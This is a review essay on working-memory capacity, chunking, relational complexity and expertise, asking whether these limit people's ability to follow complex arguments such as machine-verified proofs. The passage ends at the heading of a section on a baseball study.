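# Working memory, chunking and expertise as limits on human understanding

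## What working memory and expertise have to do with understanding

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and work on at once, such as the digits of a phone number between reading and dialling, or the running total in a sum done without paper. Most people who read the letters BIC IAJ FKI RSU SAF once and look away will forget some of them. Moving the last F to the front and regrouping the letters gives FBI CIA JFK IRS USA, which a reader familiar with the United States can repeat with little trouble. *New Information Is Easier To Learn When Composed of Familiar Elements* (Rea, 2015) uses this pair to introduce memory research at Carnegie Mellon University.

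Long-term memory is the lasting store of a person's knowledge, and it has no known practical limit on its size. For most American readers, it holds "FBI" as a single unit. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, introduced the word chunk for a group of elements that long-term memory already holds as one unit, so that the group takes one place in working memory. What counts as a chunk depends on what the person knows. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, splits FBICIAUSA into three units and notes that this works only for people who know the abbreviations. Portrat, Guida and colleagues (2015), in *Promoting the experimental dialogue between working memory and chunking*, asked 100 French students about PSG, the football club Paris Saint-Germain, and all of them recognised it, though to many other people PSG is just three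 letters.

The difficulty of ordinary reading also depends on what the reader knows. A practised reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one element, while someone still learning to read English has to hold many squiggles in mind at once and work out how they combine. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) give this example in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* and conclude that any measure of complexity that ignores the reader's knowledge is "largely useless".

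Experts also have looser pieces of knowledge called schemas. A schema is organised knowledge in long-term memory that lets a person recognise what kind of case they are facing and what goes with it. Sweller and colleagues discuss a school problem in which a car accelerates uniformly from rest for one minute, reaching 2 kilometres per minute, and the student must work out how far it has gone. A beginner has to keep in mind the starting state, the goal, the gap between them and any formula that might close the gap. Someone with the right schema recognises steady acceleration from rest, knows that the average speed is therefore half the final speed, and answers one kilometre. For the purpose of understanding, expertise is a large stock of chunks and schemas in one field, together with skill at using them. Chess masters have it for positions from real games, which they can rebuild after a brief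 look far better than beginners can.

In work published in 1974, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch tested how much memory for a short list has to do with reasoning. They asked healthy adults to hold irrelevant material in mind while reasoning, reading prose or learning lists. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2025) recall in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that a light load did little or no harm and a load that filled short-term memory did moderate harm in all three activities. Doctors also knew of a patient with a very short memory span who had no obvious general trouble with thinking. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the short-term store is only one part of working memory, and that another part, which directs attention, also plays a role in thinking. A memory-span test therefore measures some of what understanding draws on, but probably far from all of it.

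### What it means to follow an argument

People mean quite different things when they say they "followed" an argument. A short proof, used as an example in *Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023), is enough to distinguish these meanings. It shows that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. Suppose n is even, so that n = 2k for some whole number k. Then n² + 3n = 4k² + 6k = 2(2k² + 3k), which is even. Suppose instead that n is odd, so that n = 2k + 1. Then n² + 3n = 4k² + 10k + 4 = 2(2k² + 5k + 2), which is also even. Every whole number is either even or odd, so the proof is complete.

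Local checking means confirming that each step of an argument follows from the steps before it. Here that means multiplying out brackets, which a reader could do without noticing why the proof has two halves. Computers do this very well, using proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Global comprehension means understanding how the parts of an argument work together, well enough to summarise, explain or reuse it. A reader with global comprehension can explain that the proof treats even and odd numbers separately because this makes a factor of 2 easy to see in each case, and can use the same method on n² + 5n.

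Mathematicians have insisted on this difference for more than a century. Hamami and Morris quote Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that some readers are content once they have checked every step, but that almost all want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. They propose that a person understands a proof when she can rebuild its plan. She must recover the author's goals as a tree, with the theorem at the root and smaller goals branching below it, and work out for herself why someone with each goal would break it down that way. The last requirement is strict, perhaps stricter than what most people mean by "understand". Teachers can test a looser version. *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof* (2020) takes from earlier research a list of seven aspects of proof comprehension. Three are local, including the logical status of each statement and the meaning of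 its terms, and four are global.

Using or extending a result is a separate ability. A reader who can extend the small proof that n² + 3n is even sees that the number 3 matters only because it is odd. The expression n² + cn equals n(n + c), and when c is odd one of the two factors must be even, so the claim holds for every odd c. It fails for even c, since n = 1 and c = 2 give 3. None of that appears in the proof. Using a result is much easier than extending it, and engineers every day use theorems whose proofs they have never read, but much of the purpose of a research field is to extend results. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes five stages in the life of a solved problem: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually it enters the subject's standard theory in a better form. Local checking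 covers verification but none of the later stages.

### Four limits that could stop a reader

An argument could defeat a person in at least four ways, and practice may help with some of them much more than with others.

One possibility is that the argument needs too many chunks at once. When experimenters prevent silent rehearsal and grouping, adults hold about three or four chunks, roughly half of the seven in Miller's title. Superbia‑Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, compare the places in working memory to pointers in a computer program, which store only the address of information kept elsewhere. If that is right, a chunk of any size could take up one place.

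Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019), in *How does chunking help working memory*, tested whether a chunk takes up only one place in working memory. If the familiar FBI takes one place instead of three, the list F-B-I-D-Q-B leaves more room for D-Q-B than I-F-B-D-Q-B does, and people should remember those last letters better. In the first experiment, students learned short lists of words by heart until each list had become a chunk, and then had to recall two lists together. They did better on an unfamiliar list when the other list was a chunk, so a chunk does free up room. But chunk size began to matter when several chunks shared the same elements, because people could no longer keep just the first word and use it to recall the rest. A chunk at the end of a list also didn't help people remember the other material.

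Portrat and colleagues saw something similar with letters. Their students read seven consonants, one at a time, and after each one judged whether four black squares lay in the upper or lower part of the screen. Some series contained a familiar French abbreviation. People recalled 5.4 letters in the right order when the abbreviation came at the start, and 4.9 or 4.7 when it came in the middle or at the end. Finding a chunk seems to take time and attention, which a reader busy with something else has little of. Both results count against the idea that bigger chunks take no extra effort, though the chunks in these experiments are much smaller and newer than those of someone with twenty years in a field.

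A reader might instead have room for all the pieces and still be unable to relate them. Relational complexity is the number of variables that a person must relate to one another in a single thought. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word at random. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mixed up words from the list and very rarely chose one from outside it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost the temporary links they needed to pick the right one. Chunking may help less with this limit than with the last, because combining two variables into one unit saves room but hides the relation between them. If the argument is about that relation, the reader has to separate the variables again.

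People have to learn chunks such as "FBI", and this takes time. Hitch and colleagues describe how a new word starts as a string of separate sounds in working memory and becomes one unit in long-term memory through repeated exposure. Repetition may not be enough by itself. In *Grouping in working memory guides chunk formation in long-term memory* (2024), Musfeld, Dutli and colleagues repeated a sequence at varying positions within longer lists and found that people still learned it if spatial grouping made it stand out. They infer that a learner has to recognise which items belong together before a chunk can form. This is discouraging for anyone who faces an unfamiliar kind of argument without a teacher to point out the groups. However, research reported by Rea found that people learn new information more easily when its parts are familiar chunks, so learning should speed up as knowledge grows.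 It may not speed up enough for a person to understand the most complex arguments within a career. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, imagines proofs so complex that nobody could understand them in one lifetime.

The last possible limit concerns transfer, improvement on a task that the person did not practise. Knowing FBI and CIA doesn't help an American reader with PSG, and chess masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are arranged at random. Schemas may carry over better than chunks do. A physicist who moves into economics may, for instance, bring along some general ways of thinking about equilibrium. If so, a person could build up expertise that applies almost anywhere. But if chunks and schemas stay within the subject where a person learned them, people have to start almost from scratch in each new subject, and understanding an argument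 that draws on six subjects takes either one person with a very long education or six specialists.

### Whether expertise removes the limit or moves it

Chunks can grow, which raises the question of whether their growth removes the limit on understanding or only moves it within one field. Miller cared more about this than about the number seven. In a 2000 email to Cowan, he wrote that his interest had been in "the use of chunking to surmount the limits of short-term memory", while everyone else wanted to argue over the size of the limit.

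Sweller and colleagues give the most optimistic answer. They hold that working memory is limited when it handles novel information, but has in effect no known limits when people draw on organised knowledge from long-term memory. Taken at face value, this means that a person who has learned the right units first can understand any argument. They are just as firm, however, that new material has to pass through working memory while it is being learned, so working memory still limits understanding of any argument whose units the reader does not yet have. How far people can get past that limit depends on how quickly they can build the units that an unfamiliar argument needs, and on how much their existing knowledge helps. A sceptic can accept everything that Sweller and colleagues say about experts and still think that people build these units slowly and that their existing knowledge helps little.

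Whether expertise can remove the limit that working memory sets on understanding matters a great deal once machines reason better than people, as they already do in parts of mathematics. In August 2026 Tao warned of major results that a computer has verified but no human can explain. That November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of 17 million lines within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). If expertise removes the limit, people can hope to catch up with such reasoning by study. If expertise only moves it, they will have to decide how far to trust reasoning they can check but not grasp.

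The evidence here comes from very different kinds of studies, each with its own gaps. Some are purely theoretical. Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2026), in *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory*, derive how short-lived changes in the connections between neurons could let chunking raise memory capacity. The journal's editors called the derivation solid but noted that the modellers had built in many features by hand.

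| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment (such as the letter series of Portrat and colleagues) | That one factor causes a difference, because the experimenter changes only that factor | Whether the result holds for knowledge that takes years to build |
| Expert and novice comparison | How people at different levels handle the same task | Whether practice made the experts better, or better people stayed in the field |
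| Long single case | How far one person can go, and by what steps | How many other people could do the same |
| Training trial | Whether a particular kind of teaching or practice improves performance | What would happen after decades instead of weeks |
| Career record | How long high achievement has taken in practice | What the same people would have done with other training, or what became of those who gave up |
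| Field case | How people cope with hard reasoning in real work | Which of many circumstances made the difference |
| Theory (such as the model of Zhong and colleagues) | Whether a proposed mechanism could produce the limits that experiments find | Whether human brains work that way |

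## Memory-span experiments: from seven items to four

To measure span, a psychologist reads out a list of digits or words, about one a second, and asks the listener to repeat it in order. The lists get longer until the listener fails about half the time. Most adults reach about seven digits. Psychologists already took that figure for granted when Miller published his paper in 1956. He compared it with other instances of the number seven and asked whether they were related.

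The paper began as a lecture, which Miller opened with the joke that an integer had been persecuting him for seven years. Much of it concerns absolute judgement, the ability to identify a stimulus without another to compare it with. In one experiment, listeners heard one tone at a time and identified it with a numeral. They never confused the tones in a set of two or three and rarely did in a set of four, but they often did when there were five or more.

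Miller measured these judgements in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, so choosing among four takes two bits and choosing among eight takes three. Judgements of pitch levelled off at 2.5 bits, or about six tones, and widening the range of pitches by a factor of twenty made almost no difference. People could tell apart about five levels of loudness and four of saltiness. The average across all the simple qualities Miller could find was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

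Miller concluded that the amount of information limits absolute judgement, such as identifying one of six or seven tones, while the number of chunks limits immediate memory. If memory held a fixed number of bits, a span of seven decimal digits, at 3.3 bits each, would put the limit at about 23 bits. People would then remember only two or three words drawn at random from a thousand, since each word carries about 10 bits. In fact they remember about five, and they remember only about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. The span does still fall from nine items to five as the information per item rises, and Miller admitted that psychologists were not very definite about what counts as a chunk.

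If memory holds a fixed number of chunks, people should be able to remember more by making each chunk bigger. Sidney Smith tried this with binary digits. A person who knows the scheme hears 101 000 100 111 001 110, renames each group of three with a digit from 0 to 7, and remembers 504716. Smith taught schemes like this to twenty people, who studied them for five or ten minutes. Their spans rose, but by less than a fixed number of chunks would imply. Miller attributed the shortfall to people losing part of the next group while they worked out the translation of the last one.

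Smith then drilled himself until the translation came easily, and could repeat about 40 binary digits after one hearing. He could hold 12 of the renamed digits, compared with seven for his volunteers, but most of the gain still came from recoding.

Miller used the number seven mainly to connect the topics of his lecture, which were the memory span, absolute judgement and the five or six dots that people can count at a glance. These lines of research had little else in common, and he called it a "fundamental mistake" to treat them as aspects of one process. He ended with the seven seas and the seven deadly sins, and said he suspected a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Many later researchers still took the number literally.

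### The case for four

A span test lets people use strategies such as silent rehearsal. Someone who repeats eight items may have been rehearsing five of them while attending to the other three. The score measures what that person can do, but it combines the size of the memory store with the person's skill in using it.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that adults hold only three to five chunks when they cannot rehearse or group the items. He looked for experiments that prevented both and used items that were each already one familiar unit. He also looked for sudden drops in performance as the number of items grew, and for indirect signs of a limit in tasks that do not test memory for a list.

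One way to prevent grouping is to show too much too fast. George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second, and people could report about four of the twelve. They had briefly seen more than that, because when a tone straight after the flash signaled which row to report, they got most or all of it. When the tone came a second late, they got only about 1.3 letters from the row, which over three rows is again about four.

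Cowan and his colleagues ran a similar experiment with speech. People played a rhyming game on a screen while a voice read out digits that they were told to ignore. Occasionally the game disappeared and they had to report the most recent list. Adults recalled about 3.5 digits in the correct positions, regardless of the list's length. When they had listened from the start, they averaged 5.4 and recalled more from longer lists. If capacity is fixed, the score for ignored lists should stay constant, as it did.

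Experimenters can also keep the voice busy by having people keep repeating a word such as "the" while they listen. Cowan found nine studies that did this with short spoken words drawn from a small set. Of their 17 estimates, 16 fell between three and five. The exception was 2.4, from a paper whose other experiment gave 3.4 under almost the same conditions.

Guesses of number made at a glance start to go wrong at about the same point. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons threw handfuls of beans into a box, glanced at them and guessed how many there were. In more than a thousand trials he made no mistakes with up to four beans and very few with five. Items recalled from long-term memory also come in groups of about this size. When Donald Broadbent asked people to list the seven dwarfs, the colours of the rainbow or the countries of Europe, their answers came in bursts of two, three or four, and occasionally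 five.

The agreement is impressive, but it depends heavily on which experiments Cowan counted. He left out those with nonsense words, long words, grouped lists, very slow lists and symmetrical patterns. He gave a reason each time, usually that the items would not have been single chunks. But he acknowledges that few of the researchers he cites had measured chunks directly, and he relies partly on the agreement of the results to justify assuming that the items he did count were single chunks. A few estimates also came out lower. People recalled only about 2.7 Chinese radicals, the components of written characters, when these had no familiar spoken names. Cowan suggested that the radicals might look too alike to serve as separate chunks, but called this explanation speculative. Selection alone seems unlikely to explain why experiments with beans, ignored speech and flashed letters agree, but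 the exact figure is less reliable than the approximate size.

In a reply to Cowan, K. Anders Ericsson and Elizabeth Kirk objected that people with enough deliberate practice can store well over four independent chunks. Cowan answered that such people link the chunks into one larger structure and unpack it as they recall. That may be true, but this explanation could fit almost any result unless researchers identify the chunks by something other than the number recalled. Pauses help identify them, because people recall items within a chunk quickly and slow down between chunks.

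### Estimating capacity from what people notice

Recall takes time, and people may forget some items while they report others. Luck and Vogel (1997) avoided this problem with a task that needs one answer per trial. People saw between one and twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen for nine tenths of a second, then a second set that was either identical or had one square in a new colour. They said whether anything had changed. They were almost perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more.

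In a common version of the task, a circle marks the one square that may have changed, and Cowan devised a way to estimate capacity from the answers. Suppose a person remembers K of the N squares. The chance that the marked square is among them is K/N, and then the person answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses, saying "changed" with probability g. A hit means saying "changed" when the colour changed, and a false alarm means saying it when the colour did not.

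- hits = K/N + (1 − K/N) × g
- false alarms = (1 − K/N) × g

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate removes the guessing and leaves K/N, the fraction of squares remembered, so K = N × (hits − false alarms). With 8 squares, 70% hits and 20% false alarms, K = 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4. A person who remembers half the squares and says "changed" on 40% of guesses would produce these rates. Cowan and his colleagues got a K of about 3.5 in several sets of data, and it stayed fairly constant for displays of up to ten squares.

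The formula can underestimate capacity in two ways. K can never exceed N, so a person who could hold four squares scores at most three on a display of three. The formula also assumes that people attend on every trial, so someone who holds four squares but misses one display in ten scores 3.6. A newer method estimates the chance of such lapses separately.

### How seven and four can both be right

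Part of the difference comes from scoring. Span is the list length that people recall correctly about half the time. Broadbent pointed out that people recall lists of only three or four items correctly almost every time, and that this limit depends much less on the kind of item than span does.

Patterns within the list explain more of the difference between seven and four. Fabien Mathy and Jacob Feldman, in *What's magic about magic numbers?* (2012), defined a chunk as a unit in a maximally compressed code, meaning the shortest description from which the whole list can be recovered. The list 3 4 5 6 9 8 7 has seven digits, but a person can store it as two units, "up from 3 to 6, down from 9 to 7". They gave people digit lists with runs of this kind and found that span depended on the number of runs. The limit was about three or four runs, or about seven digits for a typical list. On this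 account, Miller and Cowan measured the same capacity, Miller before compression and Cowan after it.

*Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* points out that Mathy and Feldman did not suggest how memory might do the compressing. It finds an early sign of real compression in an experiment by Timothy Brady and colleagues, reported in *Compression in visual working memory*. People saw four circles, each with two rings of different colours, and then had to recall the colour of one ring. Some pairs of colours appeared more often than others. People remembered the colours in these frequent pairs better, and the number of colours they seemed to hold in memory rose during the experiment.

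In the electronic game Simon, players repeat a growing sequence of lights. Adults reach about seven lights, but *Developmental Abilities to Form Chunks in Immediate Memory* concludes that they probably do not remember these as seven separate chunks. Across 6,580 trials, players were less likely to recall a sequence correctly the harder it was to compress.

Juan Pascual-Leone, a psychologist who studies how children's thinking develops, defends a capacity of about seven on other grounds. He argues that Cowan counted only the things people hold in mind and left out the procedures they need to keep active, which also take up attention. Cowan replied that people see the material in Pascual-Leone's tasks for a long time, so they can rehearse and group it.

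Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments on this disagreement. In Pascual-Leone's task, people first learn nine rules, such as pressing one key for red and another for square. They then see figures that combine between two and eight of these features, and press the key for each feature they notice. Pascual-Leone assumes that a person with capacity k looks k times and takes in up to k features each time, so some looks land on features already seen. A formula from physics for balls falling at random into boxes predicts how many features the person will report. For a figure with eight features, it predicts that a person who can hold only four at a time will report between five and six.

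Morra and colleagues showed the figures for either a long or a short time and, after adjusting the assumed number of looks, got the same capacity from both. But in the coloured-squares task, people scored higher with five seconds than with about a tenth of a second, which suggests that they used the extra time to group the squares, as Cowan had argued. Pascual-Leone's task gave a capacity one unit higher than the brief version of the squares task, and scores on the two tasks were correlated. Morra and colleagues think that both tasks measure the same capacity, but that people doing the squares task use one unit for the comparison. On this account, both sides are partly right, though one unit is much less than the gap between four and seven.

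### Fixed slots or a divisible resource

The estimates so far assume that working memory has a few slots and that a person either has an item or doesn't. Other psychologists think that people divide a single resource among all the items, so each extra item makes their memory of the others less precise. Someone following an argument with five premises would lose one of them on the first view, and remember all five a little vaguely on the second.

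Luck and Vogel's results favour slots. They showed people bars that could differ in size, orientation, colour and the presence of a gap, and people remembered all four features of a bar as easily as any one of them. If each feature drew on a shared resource, four features should have been harder to remember than one. The steady value of K across larger displays also fits a fixed number of slots.

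Bays and Husain (2008) asked for finer judgements. They showed people up to six items and then asked which way one of them had moved or turned. Precision fell even when the number of items rose from one to two. A simple slot account predicts no drop there, because slots are still free. Ma, Husain and Bays later developed the general view that people spread attention flexibly over everything they are trying to remember.

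Capacity also depends on the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people hold four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes. This is easy to explain if complex objects take up more of a limited resource. Someone who thinks memory has a fixed number of slots can reply that an unfamiliar shaded cube is several chunks, but they then need an independent way to count the chunks.

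Even the break at four in counting may not require a memory with four places. In a reply to Cowan, S. E. Avons, Geoff Ward and Riccardo Russo suggested that people estimate every quantity with an error that grows with its size. With three beans, the error is small enough that rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right answer, but with nine it is too large. Cowan partly agreed. He expressed capacity as a whole number but thought it probably results from an underlying quantity that varies continuously.

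The dispute was still unsettled in 2026, despite comparisons of mathematical models. Morra and colleagues mention one comparison in which the best model had a limit of 6.4 items, rather than four or no limit at all. Some findings hold either way. Oberauer analysed his word-list results first on the assumption that people either remember or don't, then on the assumption that memories vary in strength, and traced the errors to lost links both times. Cowan's limit remains in wide use. Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott (2024), in *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, present three to five as the limit for words and pictures alike, and warn teachers not to assume that students have separate verbal and visual allowances that can be added together.

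### Differences between people

Individuals vary considerably around the average of four. In the experiment with ignored digits, adults ranged from about two to almost six. The highest scorer was probably not secretly listening to the digits, because a listener would have recalled more from longer lists and this person did not. Luck and Vogel's subjects ranged from 2.2 to 4.7. Children's recall of the ignored digits increased with age, from 2.3 at six or seven to 3.0 at about nine or ten.

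Nobody knows why people differ in capacity. One hypothesis is that each item takes one beat of a fast brain rhythm, and the whole set has to fit into one cycle of a slower rhythm. With 40 fast beats and 10 slow cycles a second, four items would fit. Cowan noted that plausible differences in the two rates would produce capacities from 2.5 to 6, about the range that experiments find. However, other researchers had used the same reasoning with a slower cycle to explain a limit of seven, so testing the idea requires measuring the rhythms directly in people whose capacity is known.

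Practice may also raise the score. A graduate student who spent months on Luck and Vogel's task reached about six items. The student's capacity may have grown, or the student may have learned to see the coloured squares in groups. People who train on digits improve far more, but they do it by grouping the digits.

### From arbitrary lists to arguments

Cowan excluded experiments in which the items belonged together or stayed in view during the test, since either would let people get round the limit. A written argument has both features, because its statements depend on one another and readers can look back at them. Cowan expected the higher, mixed estimates to matter in comprehension and problem-solving, where people rehearse, regroup items and draw on what they know.

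Recall is also an imperfect measure of understanding, since a person can repeat a seven-word sentence from an unfamiliar field without grasping it, and most people who understand a page could not recite it. Researchers can also learn little from lists about how familiar things escape the limit. Morey and colleagues describe experiments in which a stranger stops someone in the street, two people carry a door between them, and a different stranger takes the first one's place behind it. About half of the people stopped don't notice the change. They would notice at once if a friend were replaced, because they would not need working memory to hold the friend's features.

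The limit does affect recall from long-term memory, however. James Nairne and Ian Neath had people rate words for pleasantness and later put each list back in its original order. People succeeded half the time with lists of about 3.75 words, close to Cowan's four, although the words had already left working memory. Cowan took this to mean that anything people deliberately recall has to pass through attention a few chunks at a time. If he is right, experts still have to recall their knowledge a few chunks at a time, and they benefit from having more in each chunk.

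Capacity may matter most for how people build those larger chunks. Cowan assumes that a person can join items into a new chunk only by attending to all of them at once, so a new chunk has about four members at most. Once learned, that chunk can become a member of a larger one. He saw no theoretical limit to this growth, provided it happened "little by little". Three levels of grouping by four, for example, cover 64 elements.

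People can extend their memory span much less when they hear a list only once. In the model of Zhong and colleagues, the network holds eight items as four pairs, then joins the pairs into two larger groups. The number of groups that can be active at once limits the total. A person who learns over months can store the lower levels in long-term memory before starting on the next. But list experiments test only whether people can recall the elements in order. A reader who can recall all 64 elements of an argument may still be unable to see how four of them from different groups constrain one another.

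## Experiments on understanding itself: relations and reading

The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has nine common words, but many people who can recite it have trouble saying who met whom. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.) Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, attribute this to the number of decisions that depend on one another. Listeners can't be sure of the subject or object of any verb until the sentence ends, so they have to fit three nouns into five grammatical roles at once.

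They therefore measure the difficulty of a thought by its relational complexity, the number of variables it relates. "The dog is big" has one variable, the dog. "The whale is bigger than the dolphin" has two. Addition relates three, since any two of the numbers in 3 + 2 = 5 determine the third. A proportion such as 4/8 = 12/24 relates four, since any three determine the fourth. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two variables, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

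Only the hardest single step in a task matters. Counting a boxful of peas takes many steps, but each is easy. A problem with three variables may also be simpler than it looks. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. A person can keep this as two lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game was played. Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. The two lists would then allow John to have played soccer at the school, which is not one of the facts. The place now depends on the player and the game together, so splitting the relation loses information.

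### Graphs with up to five variables

Halford and colleagues put the adult limit at one relation among four variables, and expected it to vary somewhat. They argued partly by analogy that chunks and variables are both independent units of any size, so people who can hold about four chunks should be able to relate about four variables. Holding things does not guarantee relating them, however. They also asked 30 academic staff and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Ten people said two factors, fourteen said three and six said four.

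Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, replaced the poll with a timed test. They chose interactions because nobody can interpret the factors one at a time. Thirty staff and graduate students, all used to this kind of data, looked at bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and completed a description to match each graph. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate. A three-way interaction might add that the difference between carrot and chocolate is larger when the cakes have icing.

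Every variable had two values, so each extra variable doubled the number of bars. To separate the effect of the interaction's complexity from that of the number of bars, the experimenters compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which together also need eight bars.

People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports that confidence fell too, and that some participants said they had lost track. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The participants had long practice with such graphs, so familiarity with a type of problem does not seem to remove the limit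 when the content is new.

The exact number is less certain than it looks, because the two studies count variables differently. The 1998 study counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction related four variables, but the 2005 study counted four variables in a four-way interaction. This is probably because the wording of the descriptions invited people to treat the gap between two bars as a single thing, "the preference for fresh cakes". The limit is near four either way, but the count depends on what people have already combined into one.

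Halford told the university that if the world had five dimensions, people would not be able to understand it. This claim goes well beyond the experiment. Mathematicians prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces by breaking the problem into parts, though few would say they can picture such a space.

### Two ways round the limit, and what they cost

A person can take the variables in turn, which Halford and colleagues call segmentation. To check that 4/8 = 12/24, for example, they can work out that 4/8 is 0.5, then that 12/24 is 0.5, and compare the results. No step relates more than three numbers. But someone has to grasp the relation among all four original numbers to invent this procedure or understand why it is valid. A pupil can learn the steps without grasping that relation. Similarly, a reader who checks a long proof line by line may not grasp its plan, if the plan relates more things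 than any one line does.

A puzzle that Sweller used shows how much a problem's difficulty depends on already knowing the steps. If Friday comes five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow? With Sunday as day 1, this is the equation x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which gives x = 4, or Wednesday. Most people find the equation easy and the puzzle very frustrating. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply to critics by Halford and colleagues, explains that people solve the equation in an order they learned in school algebra. For the puzzle, they have to work out the order themselves, which requires first understanding the structure of the whole problem.

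The other way round the limit is to fuse several variables into one chunk. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables, but a driver reads it off a dial as one. The single chunk hides the distance and time. A dial at 60 kilometres per hour does not show whether the car took two hours to cover 120 kilometres or half an hour to cover 30. To work out that doubling the distance and halving the time quadruples the speed, the driver has to go back to the formula and relate all three variables again. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies the theory to patients, adds that the fused version is adequate for anyone who only wants to know the current speed.

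Once fused, speed can become part of a larger idea. Acceleration is the change in speed divided by the time the change takes, and force is mass times acceleration. A physics student learns each of these in turn and never has to relate more than four variables. Written out in full, with each speed as its own distance over its own time, the formula for force has seven:

force = mass × (distance₂/time₂ − distance₁/time₁) ÷ time taken to change speed

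If the theory is right, nobody relates all seven at once, and a physicist moves between levels, unpacking one chunk at a time. Halford and colleagues think a major function of expertise is to supply such chunks.

Someone who can do neither may fall back on a simpler version of the problem. Halford and colleagues compare this to a researcher who runs an experiment with three factors but analyses them only two at a time. Most of the conclusions would be right, but the researcher would miss anything that depended on all three together. In an example Halford gave for the university, a worker coordinating fire-fighting under pressure may base a decision on a simplified picture and get it wrong. This may be the worst outcome for someone trying to follow an argument, because the simplified picture can feel complete. In the graph experiment, though, people's confidence fell along with their accuracy.

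### Objections to the theory

Pascual-Leone, who had argued for a capacity of seven, was one of several psychologists who published comments on the 1998 article. He complained that chunking and segmentation were loopholes, because whenever people handled more than four variables, the theorists could say that people had combined some or taken some in turn. Halford and colleagues answered that people cannot take variables in turn when the variables interact, and that an analysis must start from an independently tested account of how people do the task. They said they had used this approach to predict which versions of several tasks would be hard before anyone had observed the results. In one of these tasks, children judge how a balance scale will tip.

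This answer is fair for laboratory tasks. Sweller, who uses a similar measure called element interactivity, agreed that the number of interacting variables predicts difficulty, but pointed out that which variables people fuse depends on their expertise. Working out what people fuse in a single task can take a great deal of research. Nobody has done this for most real arguments, so the theory can seldom predict whether a particular reader will be able to follow a particular proof.

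Chalmers and McGonigle objected that people often do not integrate relations at all. Even pigeons trained to pick A over B, B over C and so on will pick B over D, and learned preferences are enough to explain this. Halford and colleagues accepted this but replied that such shortcuts work only for a narrow range of tasks. If someone hears once that John is smarter than Stan and that Tom is smarter than John, each statement alone leaves two possible places for John, and both are needed to put him in the middle. They also reported a test in which children worked out the order of coloured blocks B and D and then had to place C. Among children who ordered B and D correctly, 42% of four-year-olds and 95% of six-year-olds placed C correctly. Learned preferences alone would have given a child no reason to put C between B and D.

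Other critics accept the measure but doubt that it covers every source of difficulty. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that a task also becomes harder when people have to keep unrelated facts ready for later. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* argues that some people fail because they cannot reliably hold even simple relations in mind. A thesis on analogies, *Analogical reasoning and working memory*, found that working memory mattered but that relational complexity had weaker effects than the theory suggested. The number of interacting variables looks like a real source of difficulty, but probably one of several.

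### Reading span

Psychologists have tried to measure readers' working memory as well as the relational complexity of problems. In 1980 Meredyth Daneman and Patricia Carpenter asked people to read sets of sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. The number of words a person could recall, called reading span, correlated quite well with general tests of reading. Jane Oakhill notes, in research on children, that ordinary digit and word spans have little or no relation to comprehension. This fits Baddeley and Hitch's finding that a light memory load barely disturbs reasoning or reading.

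Sixteen years later, Daneman and Philip Merikle combined the results of 77 studies. Tasks that required people to store and process information at the same time predicted comprehension better than tasks that only required storage, and the verbal versions predicted it best.

The reason for this is less clear. Daneman and Carpenter thought that good readers read more automatically and so have more room left for the last words. If that were the full explanation, reading span would be partly a result of reading skill and could hardly explain it. But Marilyn Turner and Randall Engle found that the score still predicts comprehension when the task between the words involves no reading, which suggests a more general ability. In *Which working memory functions predict intelligence?* (2008), Oberauer, Süß and colleagues found that how well people combined separate elements into relations predicted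 reasoning at least as well as storing and processing did. All these results are correlations, and a person with a modest span may still understand a great deal about a familiar subject.

### The baseball study

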